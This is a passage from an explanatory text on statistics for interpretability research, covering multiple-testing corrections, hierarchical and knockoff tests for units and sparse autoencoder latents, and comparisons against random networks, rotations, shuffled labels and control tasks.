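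Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar effect in an image classifier. They labelled 123 units with Network Dissection using two picture collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the units received very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table unit with one collection and a horse unit with the other. They also tested learned features by fitting a direction for each of 32 concepts in each collection. The directions separated their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular.

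Sometimes the right concept is missing from the probing set. INVERT labelled one ImageNet unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 pictures with text watermarks, half of them in Chinese, and the label changed to "Chinese text" with an AUROC of 0.99. Adding more pictures from the original collection, however many, would not have revealed this.

Mixing several collections of text only partly prevents the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used prompts from a large mixture of text sources, with at least two sources in each set. The paper notes that the illusion could still arise if a unit reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

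Pooling collections of pictures can also make a unit appear to respond to something when it does not. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' data, dogs appear in 12 per cent of the 10,103 Pascal pictures and 0.5 per cent of the 19,733 from ADE20k. A unit that was active on every Pascal picture, perhaps because of how the photographs were taken, and on no others would have an AUROC for dogs of 0.5 within each collection, because it does not respond to dogs. In the pooled data its AUROC would be 0.81, because most pictures with dogs come from Pascal. Computing the AUROC separately for each collection avoids this error and also shows whether a response holds across collections.

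### When a negligible response is significant

With enough inputs, the rank test will reject the null hypothesis for almost any unit, because few activations are exactly unrelated to a common concept. Suppose a unit's AUROC for dogs is 0.51, meaning that a random dog picture activates it more than a random picture without a dog 51% of the time. With 500 pictures in each group, that AUROC is about half a standard error from 0.5. With 50,000 in each group, it is 5.5 standard errors away and the p-value is 0.00000004, even though the unit is no better at detecting dogs.

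Many researchers therefore require the estimated effect to exceed a minimum, in addition to a small p-value, as the agricultural study did with Cliff's delta. This is an improvement, but if the true effect is exactly at the minimum, the estimate will still exceed it about half the time. It is better to test the null hypothesis that the effect is no larger than the minimum, for example that the AUROC is at most 0.75, and to reject it only if the estimate exceeds 0.75 by more than sampling error would plausibly explain.

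This requires a standard error that is valid when the AUROC is not 0.5. For each dog picture, let $V$ be the share of other pictures that it outranks, and for each other picture let $W$ be the share of dog pictures that outrank it. The standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_V^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_W^2}{n_0}}$$

where $s_V$ and $s_W$ are the standard deviations of these shares. Suppose the estimate is 0.82 from 50 dog pictures and a very large number of others, and $s_V$ is 0.2. The standard error is 0.028, so the estimate is 2.5 standard errors above 0.75 and the claim passes at the 5 per cent level. An estimate of 0.78 would not pass, although it is also above the minimum and is overwhelmingly significant against 0.5.

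Every formula above assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring words in a document have related activations, so a large sample of text often gives less precise estimates than its size suggests. If a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) consists of documents of 1,000 tokens each, and activations within a document have a correlation of 0.05, the average activation is only as precise as it would be with about 200,000 independent tokens. The usual formula would give a standard error seven times too small. Resampling whole documents instead of single tokens corrects the standard error.

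## Testing thousands of correlated units at once

If a sparse autoencoder has 32,768 latents and none of them is related to dogs, testing each for a relationship at the 0.05 level produces about 1,638 false positives on average. Correlation between the latents changes the spread of this number but not its average. With independent tests, the number would nearly always fall between 1,550 and 1,720. If all the latents were copies of a single one, there would be no false positives 95 per cent of the time and 32,768 the rest of the time.

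### Two error rates

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test rejects its latent's null hypothesis only if the p-value is at most 0.05/32,768, or about 1.5 in a million. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The probability of at least one false rejection, called the family-wise error rate (FWER), is therefore at most 0.05, however the latents are correlated.

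For a test statistic that is roughly normal, reaching 80 per cent power at the stricter threshold takes only about four times as many inputs as a single test at 0.05, and more inputs are usually easy to get. A bigger problem is that the p-values have to be accurate far into the tail, where the normal approximation is unreliable for a latent that is active on only a handful of inputs. Shuffling the labels avoids the approximation, but a p-value from $B$ shuffles cannot be lower than $1/(B+1)$, so reaching the stricter threshold would take at least 655,359 shuffles.

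Someone who expects hundreds of real effects may accept a few false ones. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. To keep it at 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $M$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05k/M$, and rejects the $k$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. The threshold becomes more lenient as more latents have small p-values. The table shows what a latent needs if the procedure rejects 500 of the 32,768 hypotheses.

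| Method | Error rate | Dependence allowed | Largest p-value rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | FWER | any | 0.0000015 |
| Holm | FWER | any | 0.0000015 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | FDR | positive | 0.00076 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | FDR | any | 0.00007 |

Holm's method improves slightly on Bonferroni by dividing the significance level, after each rejection, by the number of hypotheses that remain. Positive dependence means, roughly, that a high statistic for one latent never makes high statistics for the others less likely. Latents that suppress one another can violate this condition. The choice of method sometimes makes no difference. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which tests for links among neural representations, reports the same set of results with Bonferroni, both FDR methods and no correction.

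FDR control can mislead when many latents are near-copies, because it counts each one as a separate discovery. Suppose a list of 1,000 rejections contains 950 near-copies of one real dog detector and 50 false discoveries. The list meets the 5 per cent target, but if a researcher merges the near-copies into one entry, it has one true discovery and up to 50 false ones.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts that required naming the right person. They tested which of 24,576 latents had different average activations on the 61 prompts where the model failed. They chose Holm's method because they planned to interpret every significant latent by hand, and 146 latents were significant.

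Between the two error rates lies the $k$-FWER, the probability of $k$ or more false rejections. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, controls it over about 10,000 latents with a method that resamples the data. The method learns from the resamples how large the $k$-th largest statistic tends to be by chance. Near-copies rise and fall together across the resamples, so they raise the threshold by little more than a single latent would. Bonferroni, in contrast, pays for every copy. (Carlson uses the latents to measure concepts in texts such as survey answers, so the discoveries are about the texts and not the network.)

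### Marginal and conditional hypotheses

These corrections apply to whatever hypothesis each test is about. For unit $j$ and a target $Y$, such as whether a picture contains a dog, the marginal and conditional null hypotheses are

$$Y\perp h_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y\perp h_j\mid h_{-j}$$

where $h_{-j}$ is the list of all the other units' activations. Rejecting the first means that the unit is associated with the target. Rejecting the second supports an information claim: the unit adds something to the rest of the layer.

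In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, the latent with the largest effect, labelled "cryptographic keys", had an average activation of 10.3 on prompts the model failed and 0.2 on the others. It was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which one person gives another "the keys", and the model failed 42 of those. The next nine latents had almost equally large effects, and when the researchers drew new prompts with different random seeds, this latent had the largest effect for only one of the five seeds. Many of the 146 latents may therefore mark the same prompts. If so, each of those latents is associated with failure, but together they amount to one finding.

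A conditional test avoids counting the same information repeatedly, but it can miss information that units share. If units 37 and 38 are exact copies, neither carries any information that the other lacks, so the conditional null hypothesis is true for both. A valid test at the 0.05 level therefore rejects the null hypothesis for each unit at most 5 per cent of the time, even if both units detect dogs perfectly and the sample is unlimited.

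Near-copies can pass, but the correlation between them, $r$, inflates their standard errors in a linear regression, so passing takes about $1/(1-r^2)$ times as many inputs as it would for uncorrelated units. That is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 500 times as many at 0.999.

Every unit in a wide layer can be redundant even if no two are copies. The small network at the start had 100 inputs and 1,000 units. With random weights, a typical input activates about 500 units, and each active unit gives one linear equation in the 100 input values. The activations of the other 999 units therefore determine the input exactly, which in turn determines the activation of unit 37. The same is true of every other unit, so the conditional null hypothesis holds for all 1,000, whatever they respond to. A linear regression cannot reconstruct the input this way, so it may still find that unit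 37 improves the prediction. That result would show only that unit 37 improves a linear prediction from the other units, which is a weaker claim than that it carries information they lack.

### Testing groups of units in a tree

If two units are copies of each other and neither can pass a test individually, researchers can test them as a pair. The zebrafish study, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, does this with a procedure called CUTTIE, which starts with a whole layer and works down towards single units.

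The procedure needs three separate samples of inputs, one to train the network, one to arrange the units in a tree, and one for the tests. On the second sample, it computes the correlation $\rho_{jk}$ between the scores of each pair of units (their activations, or their relevance to the output) and defines the distance between them as $1-|\rho_{jk}|$. It then repeatedly merges the two closest groups, where the distance between groups is the distance between their least similar members. The resulting tree has single units at the bottom, strongly correlated units joined just above them, and the whole layer at the top. Because the third sample is not used to build the tree, a poor tree can reduce power but cannot cause false rejections.

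At each group $C$, the procedure tests whether the units in $C$ carry information about $Y$ beyond the units outside it. It uses the generalised covariance measure of Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters. For a single unit $j$ and input $i$, let $R_i$ be the scores of the units outside the group. One regression predicts the target from $R_i$, another predicts the unit's score from $R_i$, and the test multiplies what is left over:

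$$T_i=\big(Y_i-\hat m_Y(R_i)\big)\big(h_{ij}-\hat m_h(R_i)\big),\qquad G=\frac{\sqrt n\;\bar T}{\hat\sigma_T}$$

where $\hat m_Y$ and $\hat m_h$ are the two predictions, and $\bar T$ and $\hat\sigma_T$ are the mean and standard deviation of the products. Suppose most dogs in the pictures are standing on grass. A grass unit is then associated with dogs. But once a dog unit in the rest of the layer has explained where the dogs are, the remaining variation in the grass unit has nothing to do with them, and the products average about zero. $G$ is then approximately standard normal.

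For a group of units, the statistic is the largest $|G|$ among them. The procedure computes a p-value by comparing this statistic with the largest values from simulated normal variables that have the same correlations, so it does not assume that the units are independent.

Shah and Peters also proved that a useful test of conditional independence between continuous variables has to rely on assumptions. If a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below a chosen level under every form of conditional independence, its power to detect any dependence is no greater than that level. Their own test is valid only if the two regressions estimate the conditional averages well enough. It also misses some kinds of dependence, because the residuals can be dependent without being correlated.

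The remaining step controls the error over the whole tree. In a layer with $M$ units, the adjusted p-value of a group of $|C|$ units is

$$p_C\cdot\frac{M}{|C|}.$$

The procedure applies no correction to the layer as a whole and the full Bonferroni correction to a single unit. In a layer of 128 units, a group of 32 needs a p-value of at most 0.0125, a pair needs 0.00078 and a single unit 0.00039. The procedure tests a group only after rejecting the larger group that contains it.

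The FWER stays at or below 0.05 because the first false rejection must be of a group whose null hypothesis is true and that lies inside no larger group with a true null hypothesis. Such groups cannot overlap, so their sizes add up to at most $M$. The procedure tests each at the level $0.05\,|C|/M$, so the probabilities of falsely rejecting them add up to at most 0.05.

The team checked this on simulated DNA, using a hand-built network with 32 units that each detect one short pattern. Sixteen of the patterns affected the response, and the network's output used eight of these. It also used eight patterns that had no effect on the response, which the team calls shortcuts. The other eight patterns neither affected the response nor were used by the network. In 200 repetitions of each scenario, with 200 to 4,000 sequences, CUTTIE's FWER stayed close to 0.05. Picking the units with the largest average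 scores, a common way of choosing units to study, selected at least one wrong unit almost every time and found about half of the right ones, no better than choosing at random.

In another scenario, the shortcut patterns tended to occur together with real ones, at a correlation of 0.5. With enough data, marginal tests with a Bonferroni correction nearly always rejected the null hypothesis for at least one shortcut, so their FWER approached 1, while CUTTIE's stayed near 0.05. This comparison disadvantages the marginal tests, because the simulation counts a rejection as false whenever the conditional null hypothesis is true. The shortcuts were associated with the response, so the marginal tests were correct to reject the marginal null hypotheses.

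A third scenario made four pairs of real units nearly redundant, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair. At every sample size, CUTTIE found almost every pair, either as a pair or by rejecting the null hypothesis for one of its units. A conditional test of single units needed at least 2,000 sequences to do as well. If the units were exact copies, more data would not help that test, but a group containing both copies could still be detected. The simulated responses were simple sums of the patterns, which made them easy for the regressions to fit, so error rates may be worse in trained networks.

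On the real zebrafish network, the team tested relevance scores in five layers at a combined FWER of at most 0.025, and CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units. The sequences came from a set of 18,000, the 1,500 most specific to each of 12 cell types. Because they were chosen by the measured response, the error guarantee applies to sequences like these and not to the genome in general. The chromosomes they came from were also used to choose which version of the network to keep, so the samples were not completely independent. The tests also assume independent observations, but neighbouring sequences on a chromosome may be related.

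If the scores are activations, a rejection doesn't show that the network uses the units. Even with relevance scores, it doesn't show that the patterns those units detect cause the biological response, since something outside the sequence could vary along with them. FWER control covers only the selection of units. The team named the patterns by matching them to the closest of 1,019 known DNA motifs, a separate step without error control. The other 240 units could still be informative, since the tests may have lacked power or the units may have had near-copies.

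### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder latents

Another approach is to give every latent a fake counterpart, called a knockoff, and see whether the real one predicts the target better. Knockoffs test conditional hypotheses, as *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) explains, so a latent passes only if it adds information about the target that the other latents in the analysis don't provide.

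Knockoffs are valid if they are generated without using the target and if swapping any latents with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged. An uninformative latent is then equally likely to score above or below its knockoff. The number of latents that score far below their knockoffs therefore gives an estimate of how many uninformative latents score far above theirs by chance.

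Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to the small language model Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, which people had labelled as positive or negative. From a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activations. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the 512 latents, adding 0.002 to each variance for numerical stability.
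2. Draw Gaussian knockoffs. Each has the same mean and variance as its latent and the same covariances with the other latents, but its covariance with its own latent is lower by an amount $s$.
3. Fit one logistic regression that predicts the label from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
4. Compute $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of the latent's coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.
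5. Select every latent with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

With a target FDR of $q=0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. At most 11 statistics were −0.158 or lower, because 11 would make the fraction 12/129, which is below 0.1, and 12 would make it 13/129, which is above 0.1. Enkhbayar lists the five lowest, which run from −0.445 to −0.297, so between 5 and 11 statistics were that low.

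Redundancy weakens this method too. If two latents are exact copies, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is zero, or 0.002 after the added 0.002. The method sets $s$ to twice the smallest eigenvalue, capped at 0.95, and uses the same $s$ for every latent, so a single pair of copies would lower $s$ to 0.004 for all 512. A latent with a variance of 1 would then have a correlation of about 0.996 with its own knockoff, and the regression could hardly distinguish the two.

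### How far to trust the 129 latents

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the examined latents "genuinely encode" information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but neither claim is secure.

The FDR guarantee requires knockoffs that imitate the latents' full distribution, which Gaussian knockoffs cannot do. One selected latent is zero on 95 per cent of sentences. Its knockoff is practically never exactly zero and can be negative, so the two are distinguishable, and swapping them would change the joint distribution. The abstract acknowledges the Gaussian approximation, but the introduction claims control "regardless of the underlying distribution". *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) measures this kind of mismatch by the ratio of the likelihood of a pair of values to that of the same pair swapped. For a latent at zero and its knockoff at 0.3,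 that ratio is infinite. The procedure may still work tolerably, because logistic regression responds largely to means and covariances, which do match, but it has no finite-sample guarantee here.

The FDR is an average over repetitions, so even perfect knockoffs wouldn't justify saying that at most 10 per cent of these 129 latents are false discoveries. Another random draw of knockoffs could also select different latents, and Enkhbayar reports only one seed. *SelectPFN* (2026) lists two remedies, deep knockoffs for non-Gaussian variables and derandomisation to reduce the variability from a single draw.

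Enkhbayar also cites the gap between selected and unselected latents as evidence of real signal, but selecting the latents with the largest $W$ would produce a gap even in pure noise. The average $W$ of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the others, and a ratio of 2 to 3 is supposed to be meaningful. If all 512 statistics were random draws from a normal distribution around zero, selecting the top 129 would give a ratio of about 2.0. Enkhbayar's other measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between the group averages divided by a typical standard deviation. It is 1.79 in the real data and would be about 2.7 for the random draws.

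The claim that the other 75 per cent are noise is less well supported. A latent can miss the threshold and still be informative, and the paper's own counts suggest that some did. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If uninformative latents are positive and negative equally often, there are at most about 360 of them, which leaves at least 150 or so informative latents. Only about 116 of the 129 selected latents are expected to be real, so the method missed roughly 35 informative latents or more. Others may be strongly associated with sentiment but have near-copies. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative statistics as signs of misleading latents, but the method uses these values to estimate how many latents pass the threshold by chance.

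The target was the label that people gave each sentence, not anything Pythia-70M produced. A latent can pass because it is active on words like "awful" in movie reviews, whether or not the model uses it. The result is therefore evidence about what information each selected latent carries beyond the other 511 in the analysis, not about how the model computes sentiment. A selected latent could also have an exact copy among the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out.

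Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, had already used knockoffs to choose which learned concepts matter in image classification, also with FDR control. Enkhbayar nevertheless calls the later work the first use of knockoffs in interpretability.

### Later work on latents

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected latents by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to an importance measure that allows for correlation. They show that a latent's score need not predict the effect of changing the latent. Suppose two coordinates are exact copies of each other and the output uses only the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a coefficient of 1, but changing the first doesn't affect the output. No correction for multiple tests can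 fix this, because the tests don't measure the effect of changing a latent.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026), a workshop paper, tests the effects of ablation and controls the false discovery rate over those tests. It uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against it. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which uses e-values to find behaviours of language models, compares an e-value to the money a gambler has after starting with a dollar and betting against the null hypothesis.

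The corresponding procedure, e-BH, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ largest e-values are all at least $M/(k\alpha)$, and rejects those $k$ latents. It keeps the FDR at most $\alpha$ under any dependence. This holds because each false rejection adds $1/k$ to the share of rejections that are false, and can only happen if the latent's e-value $e_j$ satisfies $1/k\le\alpha e_j/M$. For an uninformative latent, the expected value of $\alpha e_j/M$ is at most $\alpha/M$, so the expected share of false rejections across all $M$ latents is at most $\alpha$.

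Khera tested 89 latents of GPT-2 small on the same kind of naming task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, and found six at a level of 0.05. Each therefore needed an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six had published labels that fitted the task. Gaussian knockoffs found none in the same data. This doesn't show that knockoffs are worse in general, because they test whether a latent carries information, not whether ablating it has an effect. Also, with a target of 0.05, the knockoff rule above selects either no latents or at least 20, since 1/19 is more than 0.05. It couldn't have selected just six if Khera used it at that level.

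Because the evidence accumulates prompt by prompt, Khera's method lets researchers stop whenever they like. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) points out that when many hypotheses are tested at once, the decision to stop depends on the evidence about all the latents, so each latent's running e-value has to remain valid when the stopping time depends on evidence about the others.

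## Comparing a unit with random networks, random directions and shuffled labels

A network that has learned nothing can pass some of these tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a version of BERT that had random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Some combinations of activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, with p-values below 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond.)

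A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these particular correlations, but not every finding of this kind, because a network's activations depend on its input even when its weights are random. A review that contains "awful" produces different activations from one that contains "superb", so with enough sentences even an untrained network's activations will predict the label with high statistical significance. To learn whether training contributed anything, we have to compare the trained network with untrained ones.

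### The Monte Carlo test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out such a comparison. First, we run the whole analysis on the trained network and record a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a classifier's accuracy or a unit's AUROC. Then we run the same analysis on $B$ null models, which lack whatever the claim is about. They could be copies of the network with newly drawn random weights. If $T_b$ is the score of null model $b$, the p-value is

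$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 2 of 99 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, $p$ is 3/100. With $B$ null models, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so a test at the 0.05 level needs at least 19.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the $B+1$ scores is equally likely if the null hypothesis is true. With 99 null models, a p-value of 0.05 or less means that the trained network is among the top five of 100, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time under the null hypothesis. This holds for any number of null models and any distribution of scores. One random network in 20 would still pass, so the paper's claim that no dead-salmon results can remain when the null models have fully random weights is slightly too strong.

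Exchangeability fails if the analysis favours the trained network. Suppose a researcher tries ten layers, reports the best one, and then runs only that layer on the random networks. The trained network has had ten chances to score well and each null model only one. The search has to be part of the analysis and run afresh on every null model. (Using the same sentences for all of them is fine.)

The null models also have to match the trained network in every respect except those the claim is about. For example, training often changes the overall size of the weights, and this change alone may make a score that depends on size differ between the trained network and an untrained one.

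A small p-value shows that this trained network's score would be unusual for a random network. The test includes only one trained network, so it provides little evidence about what other training runs would produce.

### Three experiments on whole layers

The paper applies the test to probes, which are classifiers or regressions trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. Each experiment uses 100 null models and tenfold cross-validation.

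The first probe predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's average activations. At every layer, the trained network did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than the random networks. At the 0.05 level, this means at least 5 of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. Someone who compared BERT only with guessing would have concluded that every layer had learned about sentiment.

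BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. An accuracy of 80 per cent on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small gain. The gap between the trained and random networks also tended to grow in later layers.

The second probe predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the word's identity, and random layers pass it on. The paper therefore recommends looking at how much the trained network improves on the random baseline rather than at raw accuracy.

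In the third experiment, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings (the vectors assigned to tokens before any further processing) but had random weights in the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced the $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

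The paper describes the improvement as slight, so that figure does not mean that the later layers add much geographic information. A gain of 0.05 in $R^2$ would be enough to produce that figure if the random versions had a standard deviation of 0.002. Much of the information the probe recovers was already in the embeddings.

### Comparing the best unit with the best unit

These experiments score whole layers. Testing a claim about a single unit, such as unit 37, requires a different comparison, because unit 37 of a random network shares only its index with unit 37 of the trained network.

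Suppose that unit 37 has the highest AUROC for dogs in a layer of 1,000 units, and a researcher compares it with unit 37 in each of 99 random networks. This compares the best of 1,000 units with 99 arbitrary ones. If training had no effect and all the units were independent, the highest of these 1,099 scores would come from the trained network with probability 1,000/1,099, so the researcher would get a p-value of 0.01 about 91 per cent of the time.

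One remedy is to compute a p-value for each unit and correct for 1,000 tests. With the Bonferroni correction, a unit then needs a p-value of 0.00005, which takes at least 19,999 null models. It is far cheaper to use the best unit of each network as the score:

$$T(\theta)=\max_{j}A_j(\theta)$$

where $A_j(\theta)$ is the AUROC of unit $j$ in the network with weights $\theta$. Nineteen null models are then enough for a test at the 0.05 level, though more would give it greater power. The null layers must be as wide as the trained one. If the researcher also searched through a list of concepts, the maximum must cover the concepts as well.

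Redundant units don't affect this test, because a layer with ten identical dog units has the same maximum as a layer with one. But a rejection shows only that the layer's best unit, whichever unit that is, separates dogs from other pictures better than we would expect from the best unit of a random network.

The best unit in a random network can score higher than chance alone would predict. With 50 dog pictures and 950 others, the best of 1,000 independent units unrelated to dogs would have an AUROC of about 0.64. But a unit in a random network may respond to green, and if most of the dogs are on grass, its AUROC could be 0.70. More pictures would bring the first figure closer to 0.5 but would not change the second.

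### Random directions

Another null keeps the trained network but replaces its units with random directions in the same layer. It requires no further training. Researchers have argued about the results for more than a decade.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked at the pictures that most strongly activated single units in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The pictures for one unit tended to share a visible property, such as a round lower stroke, but so did the pictures with the highest values along a random direction (a random combination of units). They concluded that single units were no better than random directions for finding meaning, and that the layer as a whole carries the information.

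In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion about a layer of 256 units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They counted a unit as a detector if its most active regions overlapped with the outlines of one of 1,197 concepts by an IoU of more than 0.04. They then applied a random rotation to the layer, making each new coordinate a mixture of all 256 units. The rotation preserved the layer's information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the rotation on two versions of AlexNet, and the number of concepts with a detector fell in both.

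The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measures. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether the few pictures with the highest activation had something in common. Pictures at the extreme of any direction are likely to resemble one another, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for sentences in BERT. Bau and colleagues required the most active 0.5 per cent of all locations to match a concept from a list. Such a match is less likely to happen by chance, but the test misses any concept that is not on the list. They also counted how many different concepts were matched, so a rotated layer scores lower if many of its directions match the same few concepts, even if each match is good.

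A small calculation shows why rotation can matter so much. Suppose a layer has 256 uncorrelated units with equal spread and normally distributed activations. One unit's activation is, on average, 3 standard deviations higher on dogs, and the rest do not respond to dogs. The dog unit has an AUROC of 0.98. After a random rotation, its weight in each new coordinate is typically about 1/16, which gives that coordinate an AUROC of 0.55. The best of the 256 new coordinates would have an AUROC of only about 0.66. If all 256 units had instead shared the same information equally, each would have an AUROC of 0.55, and the best coordinate after rotation would usually have a higher AUROC than any of them.

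Rotation also fits the Monte Carlo test neatly. The null hypothesis is that the unit axes are no more special than a randomly chosen set of axes. We draw $B$ random rotations, take the best coordinate from each, and compare it with the best unit. (The elementwise nonlinearity gives a reason why the axes could be special, but it does not guarantee that they are.)

The result depends on the scale of the units. If we multiplied the dog unit's activation by 100, it would dominate almost every rotated coordinate. Nearly all of them would look like dog detectors, some with the sign reversed, and unit 37 would no longer stand out. Dividing each unit's activation by its own spread before rotating prevents this.

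*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations as a null that takes little compute, but they can't test an ordinary linear probe trained on the whole layer. The probe can adjust its weights to undo the rotation, so its accuracy stays the same. Every null model would tie with the trained network, and the p-value would always be 1. Rotation is informative only for scores that treat the units separately.

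### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels is the oldest of these comparisons. The researcher reassigns the labels "dog" and "no dog" at random among the pictures and leaves the network and its activations unchanged. The null hypothesis is that the activations are unrelated to the labels. If it is true and the pictures are independent, the real labelling is exchangeable with the shuffled ones. The hypothesis can be false for a random network as well as a trained one, because a random network's activations also depend on the input.

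Shuffling labels can also remove relationships that the test should preserve. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activation vectors from the written-out reasoning of two language models, to predict whether patching a vector into another run of the model would succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among vectors from the same position. For all 50 probes at the layers they focused on, the AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

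Shuffling the labels only within each picture collection would also help with the pooled data, where a unit that was active on every Pascal picture looked like a dog detector. The unit would have the same misleading AUROC on the shuffled data, so the test would not reject the null hypothesis.

Control tasks address the separate concern that the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a past-tense verb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy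 on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns arbitrary labels almost as well. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One possible reason is that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

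Critics question how much a control task can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself, and it scored 74.5 per cent on a control task and 94.3 per cent on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the measure's assumption that the probe must learn random labels without help from the representation.

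Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline and interprets high selectivity as evidence that the representation genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity does not show where the property came from, however, and Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to complement random networks, not to replace them.

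A single unit with a threshold can hardly memorise thousands of words, but searching through thousands of latents creates a similar problem. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a separate latent for each common word. Its best latent for "dogs" will have an AUROC close to 1, but so will its best latent for any other common word. Repeating the search for randomly chosen words of similar frequency would reveal this. The latent does respond to "dogs", but its high AUROC is no evidence that the network represents "dogs" differently from other common words.

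Beating each of these nulls supports a different statement:

| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Architecture, inputs and labels | The trained network scores higher than untrained ones |
| Some layers redrawn | The other layers, such as the embeddings | The trained weights in those layers raise the score |
| Activations rotated | All the information in the layer | Units match the concept better than random directions do |
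| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | The activations are associated with the labels |
| Control task | The probe, and one fixed label for each word | The probe does better than by memorising arbitrary labels |

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The best-known result with random networks concerns learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three kinds of random networks. One kind had the weights from before training. The other two replaced each trained weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance, either throughout the network or everywhere except the embeddings.

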